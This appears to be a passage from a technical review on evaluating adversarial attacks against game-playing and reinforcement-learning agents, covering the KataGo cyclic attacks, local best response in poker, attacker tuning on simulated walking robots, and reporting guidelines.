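The researchers built a ring in an 11-by-11 position that Black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, but the estimate fell to 1.7% when they swapped one stone to break the ring. With 2,048 visits, it also evaluated the original position correctly, so extra search can compensate for the network's error in some positions.

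The researchers now suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its blind spots. This is still a hypothesis, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would learn to judge rings correctly. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, KataGo's developer notes that the attack on the transformer is still a cyclic attack.

Wang and colleagues had earlier played the original adversary, unchanged, against two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%; 95% interval about 3% to 12%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%; 95% interval about 1% to 8%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. Because the adversary won almost every game against KataGo, a reader could take these low rates as evidence that the other two programs mostly lack the weakness.

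Human players have used the cyclic strategy to beat Go programs other than KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people have beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. Against other programs, the adversary was handicapped because its search kept predicting the moves KataGo would make, whereas a person who understands the strategy can adjust it to the opponent during the game. The transfer rates measure how well one adversary trained against KataGo plays against other programs. Nobody in these tests trained an adversary directly against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

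### Three definitions of robustness

A defended program can resist old attacks, make new ones harder to develop, or use extra search better, and still lose by making a blunder that a beginner would avoid. Tseng and colleagues use three definitions to distinguish these properties.

Human robustness concerns mistakes that a person would not make. Its definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and may hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the observer can never find moments where that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. The observer chooses the moments because the person could not be expected to foresee when the program will fail. None of the defended programs meets this standard. Against the cyclic attacks, an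 amateur who took over at the right time could capture the stones inside the ring.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a victim π with a fixed amount of search, and a chosen level p, it is

R(π, p) = the least compute that trains an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of games

where the adversary may use no more computation per move than π. Every successful attack puts an upper limit on R. For example, the May 2024 network lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary with 3,671 GPU-days of training, including its earlier stages, so R at p = 0.44 is at most 3,671. A failed attack puts no lower limit on R, because a cheaper method may exist that nobody has tried.

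The value also depends on whether the attacker has access to the victim's weights. An attacker who can copy them has an opponent that wins half its games against the victim without any training, so the white-box value at p = 0.5 is zero for every program. Without the weights, an attacker could repeat the victim's whole training, so the value at p = 0.5 is at most the amount of training the victim received.

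Researchers can also express R as a share of the victim's training compute, but any error in the estimate of that compute carries over to the share. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the 2022 network took 21,681 GPU-days. The earlier estimate was 15,881, which understated the search per move in the later stages of training. This revision alone reduces the original cyclic adversary's share from 14% to about 10%.

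Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim gets more search, compared with its win rate against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the victim is poor at correcting its own mistakes. By this test, none of the defended programs was strongly robust against the most effective adversaries. They did better against the gift adversary and the one that levelled off at 4%, both of which stopped working as the victim's search increased.

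### What the defences gained

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The undefended 2022 network lost 72% of games at ten million visits. The defended programs used far less search, only 65,536 visits, yet the highest adversary win rates that Tseng and colleagues found were 56% against the May 2024 network and 42% against the final victim of the nine rounds. The comparison is rough because the adversaries differ in training.

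Attacks also took more compute for anyone starting from nothing. The original run was winning about 65% of games at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days. The adversary that won 75% against the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train, but earlier attackers had already done most of that training, and the final stage took only 293. A report that gives the compute used for an attack should therefore include both the total and the extra amount needed by someone who starts from an existing adversary.

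In 2023, Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolated that an attack might need about 10,000 GPU-days to reach a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. A year later, the 293 extra GPU-days were enough for a 75% win rate against a network with 4.7 times as much training on adversarial positions. The targets and win rates differ, so the later result does not refute the estimate, but it suggests that a slow attack should not be taken as proof that a faster one is impossible.

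The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked, even in the 2025 revision of their paper. KataGo also began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that month, but the researchers left these out because their modified software could not run them without further engineering. Their results therefore do not show how KataGo networks from 2025 and 2026 would fare. The earlier reversals are a reason to expect that some cyclic attack still works, but testing this would require an adaptive attack on the newer networks.

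## Poker: testing the attack on strategies of known weakness

When an attack on a defended Go program failed, the losses didn't show whether the program was strong or the attack was weak. Poker researchers can partly separate these explanations because they know exactly how exploitable some simple poker strategies are. They can run an attack on those strategies and measure how much of the known weakness it exploits.

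Most of this work uses heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand and the chips already bet), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by any amount up to a whole stack of chips. Before each deal, one player puts in a forced bet called the big blind and the other puts in half as much, and they swap roles after every hand. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb when putting in the big blind and 500 when putting in the smaller bet, an average of 750 per hand. Professionals regard a margin of 50 mbb per hand as sizeable.

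Because the players swap seats, the game value is zero. An opponent's average winnings are therefore already a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

### How local best response works

No-limit hold'em has over 10^160 decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), a short search that needs no training. LBR needs gray-box access because it uses the probability of each action the victim could take with every hand the victim might hold.

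LBR keeps a probability for each pair of private cards that the victim could have. It rules out pairs that include its own cards and starts with the rest equally likely. Whenever the victim acts, LBR multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the victim would act that way with those cards, then rescales the results to add up to one. The resulting probabilities are exact.

To choose a move, LBR assumes that nobody will bet again after the victim's reply. It then compares these values:

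value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × c

value of betting b = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)]

Here w is LBR's chance of having the better hand at the end, c is the cost of calling, and f is the chance that the victim folds to the bet. The chance w′ is w calculated over only the hands the victim would not fold. LBR takes the option with the highest value and folds if none is positive.

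Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, LBR has nothing to call, and its chance of winning is 40%. Checking, which means calling a bet of zero, is worth 40 chips. Suppose the victim would fold to a 100-chip bet 60% of the time, and LBR would beat the remaining hands 25% of the time. The bet is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100) = 50 chips, so LBR bets.

Players usually keep betting, so these values are often wrong. The lower bound is still valid because it comes from the chips LBR wins by legal play in actual hands.

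### Results against strong programs

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for an annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. These programs play strategies computed for a simplified version of poker that groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bets another amount, the program treats it as one of the allowed sizes. Lisý and Bowling also tested Full Cards, a program whose simplified game distinguishes every hand but allows only four actions (fold, call, bet the size of the pot, bet everything).

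Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) ran LBR against DeepStack, a different kind of program. It recalculates its strategy each time it acts, based on the actual cards and bets, and uses neural networks to estimate the value of later positions.

The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb per hand with 95% intervals. In the last two columns, LBR could only check or call in the first two rounds.

| Victim | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
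|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 ± 68 | 619 ± 117 | 4,040 ± 147 | 5,062 ± 152 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 ± 56 | 574 ± 125 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,675 ± 152 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 ± 50 | 763 ± 84 | 4,020 ± 115 | 3,763 ± 104 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 ± 47 | 2,429 ± 134 | 2,597 ± 140 | 3,302 ± 122 |
| Full Cards | −424 ± 37 | 1,607 ± 76 | −536 ± 87 | 2,403 ± 87 |
| DeepStack | −428 ± 87 | not reported | −383 ± 219 | −775 ± 255 |

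With its best setting, LBR won at least 3,302 mbb per hand from each competition program, more than four times what a player who always folds would lose. Matches between the top three programs of 2016 did not reveal this weakness, because the winning margin in each was less than 24 mbb.

Most of the weakness came from grouping hands together. LBR won over 4,700 mbb from each Hyperborean program even when LBR was limited to bet sizes included in that program's model of the game.

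### Why more betting options can weaken LBR

Extra options can hurt LBR, although they can't hurt an exact best response, which can ignore them. Against Hyperborean 2013, LBR won 1,048 mbb when it could only fold or call, but 619 mbb when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round.

This happens because LBR bets as soon as its estimate favours betting. A large early bet may make the victim fold while the pot is still small, or commit LBR's chips before the victim's later actions reveal more about its hand. When LBR had to wait until the last two rounds to bet, its winnings rose to 5,062.

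Testing against a strategy that always calls shows how much betting early can reduce an attack's winnings. The best response to this strategy is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above half. That happens in half of all hands, and the bet wins three times out of four. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in every round and 49 when it had to wait for the last two rounds.

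An evaluator should therefore try several settings and report them all. If adding options lowers the score by more than chance would explain, the search has missed a better strategy.

### How DeepStack's null result was worded

Moravčík and colleagues report that LBR lost to DeepStack by over 350 mbb per hand, which is a point estimate. In its best setting, LBR lost by 383 mbb per hand, with a 95% interval from 164 to 602.

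The DeepStack paper's main text gives two possible explanations for the null result. Finding DeepStack's weaknesses may take a more sophisticated search, or DeepStack may be much less exploitable than the earlier programs. The supplement adds that the tests do not prove DeepStack flawless. This is a good way to report a null result because it leaves open whether the attack was weak or the victim was strong.

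The summary table is easier to misread. It lists an exploitability bound of 4,675 for Hyperborean and 0 for DeepStack, with a note that LBR found no positive bound. Zero is correct, but it is a lower bound for every strategy in the game, so "none found" would be clearer.

The same check that Holeček and Lisý used shows that LBR's search missed a better strategy against DeepStack. LBR lost by at least 164 mbb, whereas a copy of DeepStack would have broken even.

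An exact best response wins 90 mbb per hand against Full Cards when both players use only the four actions Full Cards was designed for. With the same bets, LBR lost 536 mbb per hand to it. LBR therefore missed a weakness worth nearly twice what a professional would consider a sizeable margin, and it could have missed a similar one in DeepStack.

With 56 bet sizes, however, LBR won 2,403 mbb from Full Cards and still lost to DeepStack, which is good evidence that DeepStack handles unfamiliar bets much better. Moravčík and colleagues also let LBR use all 56 sizes in the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its networks. LBR lost 602 ± 214 mbb to DeepStack in this setting, but won between 847 and 1,227 from three of the competition programs and Full Cards. Testing a suspected weak point was sensible, but none of those programs depends on a neural network's estimates, so their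 losses do not show that LBR would detect a badly trained network.

DeepStack won 486 ± 40 mbb per hand from 33 professional players over 44,852 hands, after an adjustment for luck. But each professional had at most 3,000 hands to look for a weakness.

### A learned attack and its calibration

Timbers and colleagues, whose chess attack appeared earlier, designed their method as a more general form of LBR. Like LBR, it uses exact probabilities for the victim's hidden cards, but it looks further ahead. It replaces LBR's assumption that betting stops with a neural network trained in games against the victim. Each experiment used roughly 132 of Google's specialised AI chips.

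They calibrated both attacks on simple strategies in limit hold'em, a smaller game with fixed bet sizes, where the exact exploitability is known. These figures are in mbb and add up both seats, so always folding costs 1,500:

| Victim's strategy | Exact value | LBR | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) |
| Always call | 2,330 | 2,310 (99%) | 2,270 (97%) |
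| Random | 8,800 | 5,690 (65%) | 7,960 (90%) |

LBR does so well against the caller because it assumes the victim will call until the end, which the caller does. Random play violates that assumption, and LBR misses a third of the value.

The table uses the results that Timbers and colleagues published in 2022. In an earlier draft, they reported that the learned attack recovered 98.9% of the exact value against random play but only 69% against always calling. LBR recovered 64.6% and 99.1%, respectively, practically the same as in the published version. Between the draft and the published version, the learned attack's weakest result changed from always calling to random play. A calibration applies only to the version of the attack that was tested, so evaluators should repeat it after changing the code or settings.

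The learned attack did much worse against a strong program. It won 1,259 mbb per hand from a reproduction of Slumbot, whereas LBR had won 4,020 from the original. If the two versions of Slumbot are equally exploitable, the learned attack found less than a third of the weakness. LBR's figure was higher because a rule made it wait until the last two rounds to bet. Without that rule, it had won at most 763 in the settings tested.

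In *OpenHoldem*, a toolkit for evaluating poker programs, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) recommend both LBR and a learned attack. They report results only for LBR, so their work does not show whether a learned attack would find more than LBR.

LBR lost to Li and colleagues' own reinforcement-learning program by over 335 mbb per hand. They accept that this does not prove the program flawless, but say it demonstrates that the program "seeks to compute and play a low-exploitability strategy". The result is too weak to demonstrate that, because LBR lost by even more to Full Cards in two settings, yet Full Cards loses at least 2,403 mbb per hand to an opponent who uses other bet sizes.

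An earlier draft of *OpenHoldem* has the same problem. It reports that LBR lost to a DeepStack-like program in four settings and concludes that the program is very difficult to exploit. But LBR could use only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, and it had already failed against Full Cards with those same actions.

### What a failed attack does to the odds

An evaluator who reports a failed attack should also report a positive control, which is the same attack run on a victim with a known weakness. The control needs the same settings, access level, training budget and definition of success as the main test. Without it, readers cannot tell how often the attack would miss a real weakness.

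Let p be the probability that the attack finds a flaw if the victim has one. It then misses an existing flaw with probability 1 − p, and it always fails if there is no flaw to find. Bayes' rule gives

odds of a flaw after the failure = odds before × (1 − p)

| p | Chance of a flaw after a failure, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 74% |

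At p = 0.3, a failed attack hardly changes the probability that the agent has a flaw. That probability also depends on the starting odds. After the run of defeats in Go, even odds that a newly defended Go program has a flaw would be too low.

The calculation needs a definition of "flaw" that includes a minimum size. Almost any trained agent in a large game has an exploitability above zero, so the chance that it has some flaw is close to 100% whatever the attack finds. A useful calculation would estimate the chance of a flaw worth more than, say, 500 mbb per hand.

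The share of exploitability that an attack recovers measures how close the lower bound comes to the true value, but it is not an estimate of p. LBR recovered 65% of the random player's exploitability, but it won 5,690 mbb, so it found the flaw. To estimate p, the evaluator has to count how many of several flawed victims the attack beats.

That estimate needs its own confidence interval. If an attack finds nine out of ten known flaws, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for p runs from about 55% to 99.7%. If p is 55%, a failed attack lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 31%.

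Each failed run of the attack multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − p only if the runs miss flaws independently. Suppose that half of all possible flaws are ones the attack can never find, and that each run finds the others 60% of the time. Then p is 0.3 for a single run. If the odds of a flaw start out even, treating ten failed runs as independent would give a 3% chance of a flaw. The true chance is 33%, because the failures don't rule out the flaws that the attack cannot find.

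### Why p may not carry over to unknown flaws

Known flaws are easier to find than typical unknown ones because somebody has already found them, often with a similar attack. Planted flaws are also easier to find if the person who plants them chooses ones the attack can detect.

Developers may also tune the attack on the controls. Timbers and colleagues say that the simple poker strategies were particularly helpful in developing their attack. This is a good use for them, but the high percentages therefore partly reflect tuning. The evaluator should set aside some flawed victims until the attack is final.

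Simple victims can also be too easy a test. In chess, the learned attack scored 90% against random play but failed against the trained victims that Stockfish could beat. In Go, the attack scored 100% against random play but at first won only about 20% and 40% of games against two trained programs. It reached around 90% once the researchers trained it against victims whose search increased in steps. The attack would have passed a control against a random player both before and after that improvement.

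Strategies with flaws of almost the same size can differ in how hard they are to exploit. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game, always folding has an exploitability of 1.00 and a partly trained strategy has 1.01, but Timbers and colleagues found that the trained strategy was harder to exploit.

A weakened copy of the victim makes a better control, because it plays in much the same way. Li and colleagues made such a copy of their DeepStack-like program by halving the number of calculation steps before each move from 1,000 to 500. The full program won 93 mbb per hand against Slumbot, while the copy lost 224, so the copy's exploitability is at least 224 mbb per hand, to within sampling error. If LBR had also failed to beat this copy, its failure against the full program would have meant little. This control covers only flaws caused by too little calculation, so an evaluator would also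 want copies with other faults, such as a poorly trained network.

### When an upper bound is available

An exact best response gives both an upper and a lower bound. The earlier draft by Timbers and colleagues reports that calculating one in Leduc poker takes 30 microseconds, compared with 150 seconds for the learned attack. Exact calculation is also feasible in limit hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points.

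The exact value can be far higher than what even a near-perfect player wins from an agent. In the draft's Leduc test, a strategy very close to equilibrium won only 30% of what a best response could have won from a trained agent, because an equilibrium strategy is built to limit losses against every opponent and does not adapt to one opponent's mistakes.

In larger games, an upper bound may hold only against restricted opponents. Full Cards loses at most 90 mbb per hand to any opponent who uses only its four actions, but it lost 2,403 mbb per hand to LBR when LBR bet other amounts.

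Training can come with a similar guarantee. Most of these poker programs use counterfactual regret minimization, a form of self-play in which the program repeatedly shifts towards actions that would have done better in earlier play. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average strategy provably approaches an equilibrium, and the upper bound on its distance from equilibrium halves each time the number of steps quadruples. But the competition programs trained in a simplified game that groups hands together, so their guarantee covers only opponents who group hands in the same way. LBR, which used its exact cards, won thousands of mbb even when it made only bets included in the simplified game.

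Moravčík and colleagues prove an upper bound for the full game:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here ε is a limit on the error in the neural network's estimates, T is the number of calculation steps at each move, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More accurate networks and more calculation both lower the bound. Computing the bound requires a limit on every error the network might make, but the paper reports average errors on sample positions. The theorem also does not cover DeepStack as it played. To act at human speed, the program considered only a few bet sizes when looking ahead, and Moravčík and colleagues state that this shortcut voids the guarantee.

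## Simulated locomotion: how attacker tuning changes the result

A poor choice of learning rates and other settings for an attacker can make a weak victim look robust. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, examined how much these choices matter for simulated bodies that walk, hop or run. They trained 2,328 attackers against each victim, where earlier work usually trained 30 to 200.

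At every step, their attackers can shift each of the victim's sensor readings by up to a fixed limit, and the victim acts on the altered readings. The victim has no opponent in the environment, so the results do not directly show how vulnerable it is to adversarial policies. The results are still relevant to learned attackers in general, because with both kinds of attack the evaluator freezes the victim and trains an attacker against it.

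### Six defences and three attacks

The bodies are a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a flat two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. The score is the total reward in an episode, which comes mainly from moving forward. A HalfCheetah that barely moves scores close to zero, and one that runs backwards can score below zero. The hopper and the walker also earn a point for every step they stay upright, so either can score about 1,000 by standing still for a whole 1,000-step episode. Without an attack, the victims scored between about 2,600 and 6,400.

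Andam and colleagues compared six defences, including their own, Advis. Each is meant to keep an agent working when its observations are slightly wrong. They used three attacks on every victim. The processor times below come from a companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026). The last column shows in how many of the 18 combinations of defence and body each attack produced the lowest score.

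| Attack | What the attacker learns | Settings | Attackers | CPU-hours per victim | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust SARSA (RS) | To estimate the victim's future reward, so that it can choose alterations that reduce it | 144 | 432 | 172 | 10 of 18 |
| SA-RL | To output the altered observation directly | 200 | 600 | 275 | 7 of 18 |
| PA-AD | To pick a harmful action, which a separate step then induces by altering the observation | 432 | 1,296 | 935 | 1 of 18 |

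The 2,328 attackers cover 776 different settings, with three random seeds for each. The companion paper describes every attacker as having a different setting, but the ranges it lists allow only 776.

PA-AD took two-thirds of the processor time and produced the lowest score only once, although it sometimes came within a few points of it. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced PA-AD and found it stronger than SA-RL in most tests. PA-AD also needs access to the victim's network, while SA-RL only needs to run the victim. An evaluator who chose one attack by its published results or access level would probably have chosen PA-AD.

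### One victim under three attacks

PA-ATLA is a defence that trains the agent alongside an adversary of the PA-AD kind. On the walker, its victim gave these results against the strongest attacker of each kind:

| Attack | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,781 | |
| SA-RL | 4,701 | 19% |
| PA-AD | 3,737 | 35% |
| RS | 1,624 | 72% |

The same victim can look fairly robust under one attack and badly broken under another, even after a search over hundreds of attackers of each kind. The choice of attacks also affects which defence comes out ahead. On the walker, Advis's lowest score across all three attacks is 2,155, which is higher than PA-ATLA's. Without RS, the attack that needs the least compute, PA-ATLA's lowest score would have been 3,737 and it would have won easily.

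Scores can also differ widely for a single attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which introduced SA-RL, reports that RS cut an undefended hopper's score from 3,167 to 794, the lowest result over several attacker settings. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) used victims released with that work but reports a score of 2,808 under RS. Its limit on alterations was slightly smaller (0.07 instead of 0.075), but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because SA-RL brought the hopper down to about 637 in both papers. Less thorough tuning of RS is a plausible explanation, though neither paper tests it.

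### Settings tuned on another victim

To find out whether good settings carry over, Andam and colleagues ran the 432 PA-AD settings against all six defences. For each defence, they listed the 5% of settings that did the most damage, which is about 22. They then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

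J ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Two lists of 22 that share five settings contain 39 different settings in total, so J is 5/39, or 0.13. Two lists drawn at random would share about one setting, for a J of about 0.03.

The defences were not very similar, so the attack settings that worked best against one often worked poorly against another. An evaluator who tunes an attack on one victim and reuses the settings is likely to underestimate the weaknesses of other victims, even after training a new attacker against each. This can easily favour a new defence if the evaluator tuned the attack on an older one.

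Some of the low overlap may be due to chance differences between training runs. Comparing the top settings from two sets of seeds against a single defence would show how much is due to chance, but the paper does not report this comparison. If chance explains most of the low overlap, an evaluator should use more of the budget for repeated runs of promising settings.

### Averages, minimums and tails

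An evaluator who uses thousands of attackers has to summarise thousands of scores, and an average can mislead. In an invented example with 100 attackers, agent A scores 4,500 against 95 of them and zero against the other five. Its average of 4,275 is higher than that of agent B, which scores 4,000 against all 100.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,275 | 4,000 |
| Median | 4,500 | 4,000 |
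| Minimum | 0 | 4,000 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 0 | 4,000 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 2,250 | 4,000 |

A ranks first by both mean and median, although five attackers defeat it completely. A real attacker would use one of those five. Andam and colleagues found the same problem when they compared five agents under the 432 PA-AD settings. An agent that failed catastrophically against some attackers ranked higher by mean and median than one that never did.

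The averages over the worst 5% and 10% are conditional values-at-risk (CVaR). CVaR at level α is the average score against the most damaging fraction α of attackers. A smaller α puts more weight on the worst failures, and α = 100% gives the ordinary mean.

The choice of α can change the ranking. On the walker, Advis has a higher CVaR than SA-Reg when α is at most 2%, and a lower one above that. SA-Reg is a defence that penalises the agent for acting differently when its observations change slightly. SA-Reg's lowest score is only 401, so a fairly small group of attackers must cause most of the damage. Andam and colleagues publish the whole curve from 1% to 10%, so readers can choose the level that suits their application.

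Means and CVaR also depend on how many useless settings the evaluator tries. Suppose the search in the example had included another 100 attackers that harm neither agent. Agent A's average over the worst 5% would rise from zero to 2,250, although the agent would be no safer. Its minimum would still be zero.

The minimum has the opposite problem, because it can only stay the same or fall as the evaluator adds attackers. Minimums from searches of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. The evaluator should also retest the strongest attacker on new episodes, just as they would retest the best of several checkpoints.

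Even the minimum in this study leaves out some bad episodes. Andam and colleagues ran each attacker for 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of episodes before averaging. A victim that fell over in 20% of episodes could score the same as one that never fell. If a single fall matters, the report should also include the share of episodes that ended in failure.

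### Search method and cost

The main study used grid search, which tries every combination of a fixed list of values. Random search draws settings at random from the same ranges and often finds good ones in fewer attempts. Andam and colleagues compared the two methods using the RS attack against PA-ATLA victims. The grid had 144 settings, while the random searches tried 7, 14, 28 or 56. No random search found a stronger attack than the grid did, but the larger searches came closer to the grid's result.

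This is not evidence that a grid finds stronger attacks for the same effort, because even the largest random search tried well under half as many settings. It does illustrate the risk of a small search. If 5% of settings produce a strong attacker, the chance that n random draws include at least one is 1 − 0.95^n:

- 30% for 7 draws
- 51% for 14 draws
- 76% for 28 draws
- 94% for 56 draws

Another team can repeat a grid search exactly, but the search can miss a good value that lies between two grid points or outside the range.

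Attacking the six victims on one body took about 8,292 CPU-hours, or 1,382 for each victim. (A CPU-hour is one processor working for one hour.) Each attacker took about 36 minutes to train on average. A report that gave only the strongest attacker's training time would understate the computation needed to find it by a factor of about 2,000. The total excludes the attacks used to choose which victims to report and the tuning of the defences.

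Tuning is therefore part of the attack budget, like training time, and the evaluator has to decide how to divide that budget. RS used only 12% of the processor time here but produced the lowest score in more than half the cases. An evaluator with a small budget would have learned more from a modest search with RS and SA-RL than from a complete search with PA-AD.

### The ranking of the researchers' own defence

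Advis has the highest minimum of the six defences on all three bodies. Andam and colleagues designed Advis, so the details of their comparison matter. They gave every reported victim the same 2,328 attackers, which is fairer than tuning attacks harder against rival defences. But to isolate what each method contributes, they tested the other defences without SA-Reg, which earlier researchers had often added to them.

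The companion paper has results for two of these rivals with SA-Reg added. These are the lowest scores across all three attacks:

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |
| WocaR-RL alone | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| Radial alone | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |

Both combined defences beat Advis on HalfCheetah and the walker, so Advis beats all its rivals only when they are tested without SA-Reg. Some of the newer defences that Andam and colleagues introduce in the companion paper also beat Advis on these two bodies.

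The way they chose the victims may also have raised the scores. They trained many versions of each defence and discarded those that did badly without an attack or against 20 randomly chosen attackers. They then ran the full set of attackers on the rest and reported the version that held up best. Because they used the same attackers to select the victim and to score it, a fresh set would give a fairer score. The 2021 paper that introduced SA-RL was more cautious, reporting the agent with median robustness out of 21 trained for each defence.

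The search for the best version of each defence also differed in size. The listed ranges allow at most 72 combinations for SA-Reg and at least 90 for Advis, not counting the choice among Advis's three training objectives. They allow up to 324 for WocaR-RL, so the extra tuning did not always favour Advis.

Andam and colleagues trained each defence with only three random seeds, too few to show reliably how another training run would turn out. The standard deviations beside their scores describe the spread between episodes, so they do not show how much results vary between training runs. Advis leads Radial by just 2% on HalfCheetah, and a new set of training runs could easily reverse that.

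### What to report about tuning

A reader needs enough information to judge whether a better search would probably have found a stronger attacker:

- **Search space:** List every setting that varied, with its values, and the settings that stayed fixed. If the strongest attackers use a value at the end of its range, the evaluator should extend the range and search again.
- **Number of settings:** Give the number of settings and the number of training runs for each. "776 settings with three seeds each" is clearer than "2,328 attackers". Include runs that crashed.
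- **Method of choice:** State whether the evaluator used a grid, random draws or manual tuning, and which victim the tuning used. If the evaluator picked the strongest attacker by its score, say whether the reported score comes from new episodes.
- **Cost:** Give the processor time for the whole search, including discarded attackers and early experiments.
- **Effort for each victim:** Report the number of settings, training runs and processor hours separately for each victim. If the evaluator tuned the attack on one victim and reused the settings on another, say so beside the second victim's score, because that score probably overstates its robustness.

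## What existing reporting guidelines require

Several published standards partly apply to adversarial-policy evaluations. The closest ones deal with altered inputs to image classifiers, comparisons between learning algorithms, and tests of language models. Each covers some of the details that changed the results in robot contests, Go and poker, but even together they don't cover them all.

### Attacks on image classifiers

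An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer, such as a photograph with slightly changed pixels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers who propose defences against such inputs. Other researchers had quickly broken most published defences, and the advice is based on the mistakes that had made those defences look strong.

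Carlini and colleagues start with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, nobody can tell what result would disprove a defence's claim. Calling the attack on KataGo "gray-box" describes the attacker's access but omits the goal of winning and the restriction to legal moves. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which describes successful attacks on seven defences, notes that researchers use such labels for slightly different sets of assumptions.

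Carlini and colleagues also insist on adaptive attacks and consider tests with non-adaptive attacks of very limited use. Each defended Go program withstood existing adversaries but then lost to a newly trained one, which supports this view.

Much of their other advice concerns whether the attack itself works:

- Run the attack for twice as long. If it succeeds more often, the original run was too short.
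- Remove the limit on how much the attacker may alter the input. The attack should then always succeed.
- Attack a similar model without the defence. If the attack is new, also try it on models with known or deliberately planted weaknesses.
- Try random alterations. If they cause failures that the attack missed, the attack needs improvement.

The first check works fairly well on the KataGo attack. It would have flagged a run that stopped at a third of the final training budget, when the win rate was still rising steeply. But it can also give false reassurance, because the same adversary had earlier made little progress for a long stretch.

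An adversary restricted to legal moves has no limit on alterations to remove, so the nearest equivalent is to weaken the victim, for instance by reducing its search. One adversary won 4% of games against a defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, but 81% at 512. This shows that the attack worked and that the extra search lowered its win rate.

Advice about the compute an attack needs is harder to apply to reinforcement-learning agents. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that raising the time needed to find an adversarial example from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. That is reasonable for images, but a tenfold increase on 2,223 GPU-days would make an attack on a Go program impractical for most people. A report on such an attack therefore has to state how much compute it used, even if the attack eventually succeeds.

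### Reinforcement-learning experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) is written for researchers who compare learning algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues retrained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games, a benchmark on which most papers had used three or five runs. The published scores put an algorithm called CURL ahead of an older one, DER. But CURL's developers had based their results on maximum scores, whereas the usual method takes the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, it did far better than CURL's published result. Their runs strongly suggest that DER is the better algorithm.

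They recommend confidence intervals based on the bootstrap, along with two ways to summarise many runs. One is the performance profile, which gives the share of runs that score above each possible threshold τ:

F(τ) = number of runs scoring above τ / total number of runs

The profile suits attacks well because it shows both how often an attack works and how effective it is when it does. If one adversary in ten wins 95% of its games and the other nine win none, F(τ) is 10% at every threshold below 95%.

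The other measure, the interquartile mean, is zero for the same ten adversaries because it drops the highest quarter of the scores, including that of the only adversary that won. It is useful for comparing algorithms across many games, where a few extreme scores can dominate an average, but in an evaluation of an attack, the extreme score may be the main finding.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes confidence intervals from tolerance intervals. A confidence interval for the mean shows how precisely the researcher knows the average result. A tolerance interval covers, with a stated level of confidence, a stated share of the individual agents the algorithm would produce, such as 90%.

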